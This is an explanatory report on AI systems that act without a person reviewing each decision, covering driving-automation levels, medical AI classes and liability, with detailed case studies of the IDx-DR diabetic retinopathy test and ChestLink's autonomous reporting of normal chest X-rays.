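# Unsupervised high-risk AI systems: AI that drives, diagnoses or prescribes without a person checking each decision

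## What makes an AI system unsupervised and high-risk

An AI system is unsupervised and high-risk if its errors can kill or seriously injure people, or do comparable harm, and its decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one. The best-known example is the driverless taxi, which brakes, turns and merges with nobody at the wheel. Another example is a diagnostic device that gives a patient a result with no physician involved. Much of the AI in hospitals and private cars is instead a decision aid, which gives information or advice to a person who makes the decision and is responsible for it.

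The abbreviation UHAI is not in general use. Engineers, doctors and lawyers mostly say "autonomous", but they mean different things by it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "full autonomy" for AI that can both make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. That is close to the meaning needed here, but it leaves out how much damage a wrong decision can do.

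In this report, an AI system is "unsupervised" when it works without a person checking each decision. This is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which is a way of training a model. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Wellnhofer, 2022) describes unsupervised learning as learning from patterns within the data. In supervised learning, the algorithm learns from examples that already include the right answer. Both terms describe what happens before anyone uses the system, so a program trained by supervised learning on thousands of labelled eye photographs can still work unsupervised.

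### The two tests

The test of harm depends on how bad an error can be, not on how often errors happen. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk in the engineer's sense, as the probability of harm together with its severity. A driverless taxi that crashed half as often as a human driver would be the lower risk in that sense, but it would still meet the test of harm because one wrong turn can kill a pedestrian.

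EU law uses "high-risk" more widely. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the term to AI in products already covered by safety legislation and to AI in eight other areas, listed in National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. These include education, employment and the administration of justice, so a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the Act. "Comparable harm" is best kept for losses about as grave as an injury, though losing a job to a bad ranking can damage someone's life.

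Whether a person reviews each decision is a separate test from how much harm a wrong decision could do. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two tools for chest X-rays. One shows a radiologist the probability that an image is abnormal, and the radiologist decides what to do next. The other identifies normal X-rays and writes their reports without a radiologist. A missed tumour is equally bad for the patient in both cases, so the test of harm gives the same result for both tools. The European Commission also separates the two questions. *Is My Use Case a High-Risk AI System?* (Nance and Evans) notes the Commission's position that human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

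In practice, an AI system is unsupervised if no person has the time, the information and the duty to stop a wrong decision before it does harm. Requiring prior approval of every decision would be too strict a test, because it would count any car with lane-centering as unsupervised. Such a car adjusts the wheel continually, and the driver approves none of those adjustments beforehand. But a driver who is watching the road is still supervising the car and has, at least on paper, the time, information and duty to intervene.

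*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of what an overseer needs. Signs of trouble must reach the person, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. The person must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action must still work by then. A distant employee with a delayed video feed, for example, may see a collision coming too late to prevent it. A doctor who signs two hundred machine-written reports in an hour is responsible for checking them but meets hardly any of these conditions.

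*Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that highly autonomous systems typically operate faster than people can react. One remedy it offers is to slow the system down or narrow its scope until supervision can keep up. People who watch a reliable machine for long stretches also become less sensitive to its failures, and they tend to accept its output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that human decision-makers will end up rubber-stamping whatever the AI suggests. Gaube and colleagues consider the most serious danger to be an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

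Some systems are awkward to classify because a person is assigned to check their decisions but doesn't do so properly. It seems right to classify these systems by whether their design and working conditions allow the person to check. If a radiologist has the image, the time and the duty to check it but only skims it, the software is still a decision aid, and the radiologist has supervised it carelessly. If the hospital's schedule allows only four seconds per image, the radiologist can't supervise the software, even if the job description requires it, so the system is unsupervised.

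### Overseeing a fleet

An unsupervised system lacks real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before harm occurs. Gaube and colleagues describe this as one of several layers of human oversight. In systemic oversight, developers watch how the system performs over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In a further layer, compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. An unsupervised system may still have many people working in these other layers, which are grouped here as fleet-level oversight, meaning the monitoring of overall performance through logs, audits and incident reports.

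Fleet-level oversight works over days or weeks, so it protects later patients or passengers but not the one an error has already hurt. It may still be the better arrangement in some settings, such as the eye-surgery robot that Cobbaert (2021) describes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices. The surgeon may know too little about the robot's state at the critical moment, and stepping in could do more harm than leaving it alone. Cobbaert considers continuous oversight and periodic review of past performance the most effective supervision for such a device.

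Remote assistance, the kind of human involvement that causes the most confusion, does not make a driverless taxi supervised. A distant employee advises the vehicle, for instance on how to get past a blocked lane, but the vehicle keeps control of its own driving and nobody has the task of checking each manoeuvre. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person drives. The main standard for driving automation added both terms in 2021, when the interviewer in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) thought they seemed "a bit over the horizon". By August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, was publishing voluntary guidance on how to train and test remote assistants and how to design their screens. AVSC (2026) calls their work an important operational function.

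The law professor Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people shape an AI product at every step, from choosing the data to training, testing and tuning it. This involvement is important when a court decides whom to hold responsible. It doesn't make the system supervised, because none of those people checks its decisions in use, such as whether a car should brake for a child stepping off the kerb.

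### Loops, driving levels and medical classes

Engineers describe the person's position with the image of a control loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts without approval while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody watches single decisions, or does so only rarely. (Gipiškis and colleagues are slightly looser about "in the loop" and ask only that a person influence most or all decisions.)

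The term "on the loop" is troublesome because it covers both a driver with a foot near the brake and an operator facing forty screens. Cobbaert avoids this problem by sorting devices according to whether the user can intervene in time. Under direct control, the device performs a task and then waits for the user. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts, and the user can step in. Cobbaert calls a device autonomous only when there is no control, meaning that the user cannot step in soon enough. In hybrid devices, the user has supervisory control over one function and no control over another, so it makes sense to apply the test of review to each function separately.

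For cars the common vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that this engineers' association first issued in 2014 and that the industry knows as J3016. It has six levels:

- At Level 0 the driver does everything.
- At Level 1 the car helps with either speed or steering.
- At Level 2 it controls both together, and the driver must supervise constantly. As *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains, this is often adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering.
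- At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it.
- At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions.
- At Level 5 those conditions fall away.

Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026) labels SAE Levels 1 to 5 in order: hands on, hands off, eyes off, mind off, and steering wheel optional. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026. Waymo's taxis are the usual example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) uses them that way in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

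The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which includes the roads, weather and speeds in which an automated vehicle is built to drive itself. Level 3 and Level 4 cars differ in what they do when they cannot continue. A Level 3 car can ask the driver to take over, while a Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, SAE's chart uses colour to separate the levels that require human supervision from those that do not. Of the six levels, the division falls between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task. Level 3 cars are unsupervised only part of the time. While the system drives, the person in the seat may be reading and reviews nothing, so the car counts as both unsupervised and high-risk. When the system requests a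 takeover, the person must drive again and supervision resumes.

American medicine has its own scale for AI, based on the CPT codes that US doctors use to report their services to insurers. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes, and since the early 2020s an appendix has sorted AI services into three classes. In the current text of the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, assistive software presents clinically relevant data without drawing a conclusion, so a physician must interpret it. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, that contributes to the patient's care. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion without a physician taking part at the time. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes under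 these classes, up from one in 2021.

The AMA's term "autonomous" is broader than "unsupervised" because it covers three levels of physician involvement. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician must decide whether to implement it, so the software is a decision aid, however independently it reached its conclusion. At Level II, the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for example by sending an alert. Whether anyone is supervising then depends on what counts as reasonable, since an alert sent to a sleeping doctor would give little chance to cancel. At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a physician chooses to intervene, so it counts as unsupervised.

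The older wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, relied at Level III on the physician's "initiative to contest". The 2026 text adds that physicians must oversee and review performance, typically over several interventions. This duty is stronger, but it applies to the results as a group, so each action still takes effect unreviewed.

### Words for errors and for liability

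Two numbers describe how well a diagnostic test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose that 1,000 people take a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, and that 100 of them have the disease. The test flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It clears 720 of the 900 healthy people and flags the other 180, who then go to an appointment they did not need. The maker can usually raise one number by moving the threshold at which the software flags a patient, but this lowers the other. Supervision matters most for the ten missed patients, because a physician who looks at the same images might catch a few of them. If the test is unsupervised, all ten go home with a negative result.

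Negligence is liability for failing to take due care. Product liability is a maker's liability for a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. In the EU, both apply to medical technology, including AI, as the industry association MedTech Europe explains in *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies* (2022).

With a decision aid, it is clear whom to sue for negligence. If a radiologist confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion, most legal experts hold the radiologist responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. When no person made the decision, the claimant has to look for negligence at an earlier stage, such as the system's development. Saenz and colleagues give the example of a developer who fails to keep test data separate from training data, and so overestimates how well the system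 works. They also expect US courts to favour physicians who follow a rigorously validated autonomous system. They may be right, but courts have not yet settled the matter, and one of the paper's authors has a post at Digital Diagnostics, which sells such a system.

### Where common systems fall

| System | Can an error do serious harm? | Does a person review each decision? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
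| Level 4 taxi | Yes, a collision | No; remote staff only advise | In |
| Autonomous eye test | Yes, untreated disease can blind | No physician sees the result first | In |
| Level 2 car | Yes, a collision | Yes, the driver must watch constantly | Out |
| Radiology decision aid | Yes, a missed bleed or tumour | Yes, a radiologist confirms or rejects | Out |
| Automatic defibrillator (implanted) | Yes, a wrong or missing shock | No | Border: may not be AI |
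| Music recommender | No | No | Out |
| AI agent | Depends on the task | Depends on its permissions | Border |

The defibrillator is a borderline case because its software may not count as AI. Pacemakers and internal defibrillators have analysed heart signals and delivered therapy in real time for decades, and Li, Williams and colleagues (2023) observe in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that whether their software is AI depends on the definition. Specialists also disagree about insulin pumps. Saenz and colleagues cite them as automation without AI, since a traditional pump follows fairly simple predefined rules. But Gaube and colleagues include automated insulin delivery among the AI systems they used to try out their oversight framework, and the AMA counts insulin dosing among the fields with AI codes. Newer pumps do more than older ones,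 which may explain part of the difference. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, but it can decide which rules the maker has to follow.

AI agents are hard to classify for another reason. An agent receives a goal from its user and works out the steps itself, often with access to other software. Reed and colleagues call this solution autonomy, as opposed to goal autonomy, which stays with the user. An agent that books restaurants is harmless, but the same agent would meet both tests if it had access to the controls of a waterworks. The classification therefore depends on what an agent can access and which of its actions need a person's consent, and it may change during a task because agents can call on other tools and agents.

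Autonomous weapons clearly fit the description, but they fall under the law of armed conflict. The traffic, product and medical law that governs driverless taxis and automated eye tests has little bearing on them. Wellnhofer traces the phrase "meaningful human control", now common in the civilian debate, to the dispute over autonomous weapons.

### Whether the line is artificial

There is a good case against a two-way split between supervised and unsupervised systems, because autonomy comes in degrees. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Gipiškis and colleagues summarise, has six steps from no automation to full automation. SAE also has six levels, and the AMA's classes and levels come to five. The same car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and at Level 2 after the exit. Carmakers now also sell "Level 2+" cars, which steer hands-free and change lanes while the driver stays responsible.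 A driver who has not touched the wheel for an hour is in much the same position as a Level 3 driver, but the two-way split groups that driver with someone using cruise control. Cobbaert adds that a Level 2 car might go 100,000 kilometres before an accident, by which time the driver may trust it too much to take over in time.

One argument for a threshold is that the law needs a point at which responsibility moves. Liability can come in degrees, because courts can split damages between several parties, but lawmakers must also give a yes or no answer on whether the person in the driver's seat may read a newspaper. In their joint report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales therefore recommended writing a threshold for self-driving into law. Carmakers already face such a threshold. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous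 driving* (2026) explains that the driver remains responsible at Level 2 and the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards.

The objection still has some force, because a threshold has side effects. A carmaker that stops just short of Level 3 can sell much of the convenience and leave the liability with the driver, who then has to supervise a car that rarely seems to need it. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series in 2026, analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, and Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025, while Level 2+ spreads. Liability only partly explains this. S&P Global also blames weak demand, slow regulation and a price of €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

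## An eye-disease test that gives its result without a physician

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Treatment works best early, so medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes. In the United States, fewer than half have one every year, and the disease causes more than 24,000 people a year to lose some of their vision, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Their paper reports the main trial of IDx-DR, software that detects the disease in photographs taken in an ordinary doctor's office.

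In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, CLP Magazine reported. The company, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the device is now called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics that have the device.

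### From the camera to the result

In the trial, an operator from the clinic's staff photographed each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A program on the clinic's computer sent the four pictures to the company's server, where one algorithm checked within seconds whether the focus, colour and exposure were good enough and whether the right part of the retina was in view. If not, the operator tried again. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. About 65 percent of patients needed only the first set of photographs, and 24 percent needed the drops.

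A second algorithm then makes the diagnosis. It has a separate detector for each kind of damage, such as small bleeds or fatty deposits, and most are neural networks. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines their outputs into one answer for the patient. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias, because the signs of the disease are the same in everyone. Race had no significant effect on accuracy in their trial.

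The test gives one of two results, which ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) quotes in full. Either the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional, or the result is "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". "More than mild" means level 35 or higher on ETDRS, a standard severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. The test is therefore designed to give patients with mild retinopathy a negative result.

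### The 2017 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 American primary care practices between January and July 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before the study began and kept the company away from it until the end.

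To determine who had the disease, certified photographers took a second set of pictures of each patient with a different camera. These pictures were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The patients also had a scan that measures swelling. The software was therefore judged against a better view of the eye than it had, which is one reason it did worse than in the laboratory, where a nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent.

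Of the 900 patients, 819 had both a usable answer from the software and a grade from the reading centre. The centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software flagged 173 of these. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, the sensitivity was 87.2 percent and the specificity 90.7 percent. The adjustment mattered mainly for specificity, because partway through the study the researchers had sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The software gave an answer for 96.1 percent of the patients the centre could grade.

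Both rates beat the targets the company had discussed with the FDA, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The margin for sensitivity was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent. Forty patients also had no grade from the centre, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

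A sensitivity of 87 percent looks better when compared with doctors' results. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases by the same scale. Those doctors saw different patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an eye doctor's examination can miss cases too.

The figure also depends heavily on how the graders define disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in patients with type 2 diabetes. The software's sensitivity was 91 percent under one grading system and 68 percent under another. For sight-threatening disease, it was about 62 to 64 percent, compared with 97 percent in the American trial.

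### What the FDA authorised

The FDA took three months to decide. Since no similar device existed, it created a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", and placed it in the middle of its three risk classes. The agency's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, limits the test to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms. The test works with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, and only a physician can order the device. Clinics may not use it to look for diabetes itself or for any other eye disease.

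These limits resemble the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, except that people have to enforce most of them. The software can reject a blurred photograph, but the clinic has to know whether a patient has already had treatment for retinopathy or has started to see floaters.

The federal regulation in the eCFR requires the label to warn that the device provides only a screening diagnosis and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. The maker must also train operators and have a protocol that defines how large a change to the device must be before it could affect safety. For IDx, a change that large requires a new submission to the FDA before the new version goes on sale.

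The agency considered missed cases the main risk and gave several reasons for accepting it. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may find what the first one missed. Patients should also see an eye doctor as usual for other conditions, and that doctor may notice the retinopathy. But the FDA also argued for the device on the grounds that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. The test is meant to reach these people, which weakens the second reason.

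### A thousand patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients with usable photographs take the test and that 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates the results would be roughly these:

| | "Refer" | "Rescreen in 12 months" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 84 | 816 | 900 |
| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |

Nearly half of the 171 people flagged do not have the disease. The cost to them is some worry and an eye appointment, which they should have had that year anyway. Of the 829 people who go home with a negative result, 13 have the disease, or about 1 in 64. (In the trial the disease was more common, so the proportions differed: 73 percent of positive results were correct, and about 4 percent of negative ones were wrong.)

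The 13 get the same message as the 816 healthy people, and nobody qualified to spot the mistake looks at their photographs. The harm depends on how advanced their disease is. Only 1 of the 25 patients the software missed in the trial had sight-threatening disease, judging by the photographs alone. Adding the scans raises that number to 4. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form, in which new blood vessels grow on the retina. A year's delay probably makes little difference for most of the missed patients, as long as they come back for another test.

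Coming back for another test may help less than one would expect, though. In a separate study for the FDA, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, using two cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. The test is reliable in this sense, but a second test is therefore not an independent chance to find what the first one missed. If the software misses disease in a particular eye, it will probably miss it again until the disease has changed. A test the following year finds the missed disease mostly because the damage is by then easier to see.

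A negative result can also mislead a patient about other diseases. An eye doctor who examines someone for retinopathy may notice glaucoma, which IDx-DR does not test for. In the trial, the software did not flag 6 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of the 6 had some form of glaucoma. The FDA's *TPLC*, a public record covering all devices of this type, lists one adverse event report, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The record doesn't name the product. The single report offers only limited reassurance, because when no second person looks at the images, a missed case may be discovered years later, if at all, and by then the patient may not connect it with the test.

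### Whether more people get examined

The strongest argument for the test is that it reaches people who would otherwise have no examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to the AI test during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor, along with an explanation of why the examination matters. All 81 in the AI group completed the examination. In the other group, 18 of 82 did so within six months, or 22 percent. (The FDA had not cleared the device for people under 22.)

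The 100 percent completion rate is less surprising given that those patients were already in the building. In effect, the trial measured how many people drop out when an examination requires a second appointment, and most did. Wolf and colleagues did not compare the AI with the obvious alternative, in which clinic staff take the same photographs and send them to a human reader, though they acknowledge that someone should. They chose an eye doctor's examination as the comparison because it is the standard of care, and they note that remote reading services vary widely in quality.

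Johns Hopkins Medicine began using the AI test in routine care at some of its primary care clinics in 2020. From 2019 to 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly eye exam rose by 7.6 percentage points more in those clinics than in the others, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, which covers more than 17,000 adults. Among Black patients, the rate rose by 12.2 points in the clinics with the AI test and fell slightly in the others. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but the clinics were not randomly assigned to use the test, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

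In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) measured how the test affected productivity at an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists. Every eligible patient who took part had the AI test, but the clinic acted on the result on only 51 of 105 working days, chosen at random. On those days, patients who tested negative went home without seeing a specialist, as 331 of 494 did. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour on those days and 1.14 on the others, a rise of 40 percent.

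The specialists were no faster. They saw about 1.12 patients per hour worked under both arrangements, so the whole gain comes from the patients whom no specialist saw. Its value therefore depends on whether those patients were healthy. Human graders who checked the images put the software's sensitivity at 93.9 percent, which is encouraging. The clinic also had far more patients than it could treat, and the specialists could use the time they saved for more complicated cases. A clinic with empty appointment slots would gain less.

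Both randomised trials had at least one author affiliated with Digital Diagnostics. Counting completed visits leaves little room for bias, but a large trial by a group with no stake in the product would still be useful.

### Newer results and rival tests

Three other companies now sell competing tests in the United States. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight FDA decisions in this category up to July 2026, including updated versions. Eyenuk's EyeArt entered in 2020, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022, and iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR in July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 88 percent in a multicentre trial. Its sensitivity was higher than IDx-DR's and its specificity slightly lower, but the two trials had different patients, so the figures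 don't show which test is better.

The companies are mainly competing to make the test easier to give. Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* quotes the maker's promise that any minimally skilled health worker can use iPredict-DR. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye and works with a portable camera. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company, report its accuracy in three trials in more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Digital Diagnostics has developed a handheld version of its test, called LumineticsGo, which also takes one image per eye. More clinics can afford a handheld camera. However, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* acknowledges that LumineticsGo's images have less contrast and cover less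 of the retina than those of the original system.

Image quality is a recurring problem outside trials. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared IDx-DR and another program with ophthalmologists in Germany, using photographs taken without eye drops. They list missing and poor images among the main obstacles to screening in practice. But at a busy Israeli diabetes clinic using AEYE-DS and a newer camera, an operator with one hour of training got a result for 245 of 256 patients without drops, according to AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026). That figure comes from a single operator and doesn't measure how often the results were right.

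False alarms can also be much more common than in the 2017 trial. *Early Detection of Glaucoma and Diabetic Retinopathy in Low-Resource Settings* reports that an AI screening system at a primary care clinic for low-income patients in St Louis detected every abnormal case but had a specificity of only 65.7 percent. At that rate, 309 of 900 healthy patients would be referred unnecessarily, compared with 84 at the trial's rate. Even so, more patients at the clinic kept up with their eye care a year later.

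### Who pays for the test and who answers for it

A CPT code for reading an image normally covers a physician's interpretation. A test without one had no obvious place among these codes until it got its own, CPT 92229. Saenz and colleagues report that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, began national coverage under the code in 2020. This was the first time Medicare paid for autonomous AI in this way, and commercial insurers followed. Medicare pays through its Physician Fee Schedule, even though no physician reads the image. Competitors can use the code too. AEYE Health (2026) advertises that clinics can bill its test under 92229 "without physician interpretation" and that the billing can be automatic.

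Clinics have another financial reason to use the test, because their pay depends partly on quality scores that include the share of diabetic patients who have had an eye examination. Wolf and colleagues present autonomous AI as a way to raise that share. Completing more examinations would improve a clinic's score but wouldn't help patients who never get treated.

The developer also took on liability for the device's errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it does this by contract, in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. The most plausible reason is that the product would be hard to sell otherwise. Many family doctors don't feel able to judge a retina, so they would have little reason to buy a device if they had to pay for mistakes they couldn't detect. A cautious doctor would also send the photographs to a specialist, and then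 the test would save nothing. The risk is also fairly easy for a company to estimate, since the trial measured the error rates and the disease progresses slowly.

Such a promise has limits. Saenz and colleagues note that AI makers can buy insurance, cap what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm that its own staff cause. A clinic that tested a patient with known retinopathy, or never passed on a positive result, could hardly blame the software. A contract between a company and a clinic determines which of them pays, but it doesn't stop an injured patient from suing the doctor. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* argues for putting more of the liability on companies and institutions as systems become more autonomous, which would make something like IDx's voluntary arrangement a general rule.

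### Who acts on the result

According to the FDA's summary, physicians should review the software's results and advise patients about referral. An eye doctor then examines each flagged patient and decides on treatment, and so can catch a false alarm before anyone receives an injection or laser surgery.

Many patients who test positive do not go on to see an eye doctor. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 9 of the 25 young people with a positive result had not seen one six months later. In Rwanda, only 53.4 percent of those referred after AI screening attended their appointment, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. Getting the result sooner helps somewhat. Of the patients there who got the AI's result at once, 51.5 percent went to their appointment, compared with 39.6 percent of those who waited for a human grader.

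*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pools six studies and finds that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening as under the usual arrangements. Results varied widely between studies, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.18 to 3.03. Four of the six studies also included efforts to change patients' behaviour, such as on-the-spot counselling, so the increase can't all be attributed to the software.

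Only positive results lead to an eye doctor. In the example above, a specialist should see 171 of the 1,000 patients, while the other 829 rely on the software's answer for a year. The physician who reviews a negative result has a duty to the patient and perhaps a minute for the review, but usually lacks the skill to tell from the photographs that the result is wrong. The test is therefore unsupervised when it gives a negative result, which is where its errors are most dangerous. Similarly, software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself leaves only the remaining X-rays to physicians.

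Without a physician's check, it is also harder to learn from the test's mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician gives systems of this kind more speed and reach but leaves them without continual feedback. An eye doctor who finds a healthy retina can report a false alarm, but nobody can report a missed case unless specialists read a sample of the negative photographs. Human graders did this in the Bangladesh trial, but doing it routinely would take up some of the specialist time the test is supposed to save.

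## Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

ChestLink reads chest X-rays and issues a final report only when it is highly confident that an image is normal. Every other image goes to a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit launched it in April 2022 with a CE mark in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices. Oxipit (2025) calls it the first autonomous imaging product to reach that class. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) announced in March that it was buying Oxipit.

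This arrangement is called partial autonomy. ChestLink works unsupervised on the images it clears. For the rest it is a decision aid, which puts urgent images first and marks suspected findings. The eye test gives almost every patient a result, but ChestLink can decline to answer. It can therefore be very cautious, because a false alarm only means that a radiologist reads the image, as would have happened anyway. (There may be some cost. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that false alarms could bias the radiologist and lead to unnecessary investigations.)

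Hospitals usually introduce the software in stages. Oxipit says the software first analyses the hospital's old X-rays and reports, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal images it could clear. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends full autonomy for departments that already run a "semi-autonomous" version.

### The confidence threshold

The number of images such software clears depends on how strict its threshold for "normal" is. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested several thresholds on 1,961 chest X-rays, one per patient, from four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists classed 1,231 of the images as abnormal and 730 as normal, counting images with only minor, clinically unimportant changes as normal.

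The software was a commercial tool that its maker had adapted for the study. It gave each image 85 scores, one for each kind of abnormality, and the highest score, after scaling, became the score for the whole image. One strong suspicion was therefore enough to send an image to a radiologist. The software cleared an image only if the overall score was below the threshold. The first two columns of this table come from the study, and the other two follow from its figures:

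| Sensitivity for abnormal images | Normal images cleared (of 730) | Abnormal images missed (of 1,231) | Share of all images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Going from the strictest threshold to the middle one clears 165 more normal images and misses about 11 more abnormal ones. The next step clears only 41 more and misses another 13. Oxipit says a radiologist at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands takes three to four minutes to read a chest X-ray, so clearing those 41 images would save less than three hours. That seems too little time saved to justify missing 13 more abnormalities, even if some are minor. The first step is easier to defend. Leiden has tested ChestLink at 99.9 percent and is studying whether to relax its threshold slightly.

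Some of the missed findings were serious. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a patch of thickened lung lining. The software cleared her image at its loosest threshold, but the radiologist had reported the tumour and sent her for a CT scan. At the same threshold, the software also missed a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein, which the radiologist's report had missed too. The software caught both problems at its two stricter thresholds. It missed another patient's faint rib fracture at every threshold, and so did the radiologist.

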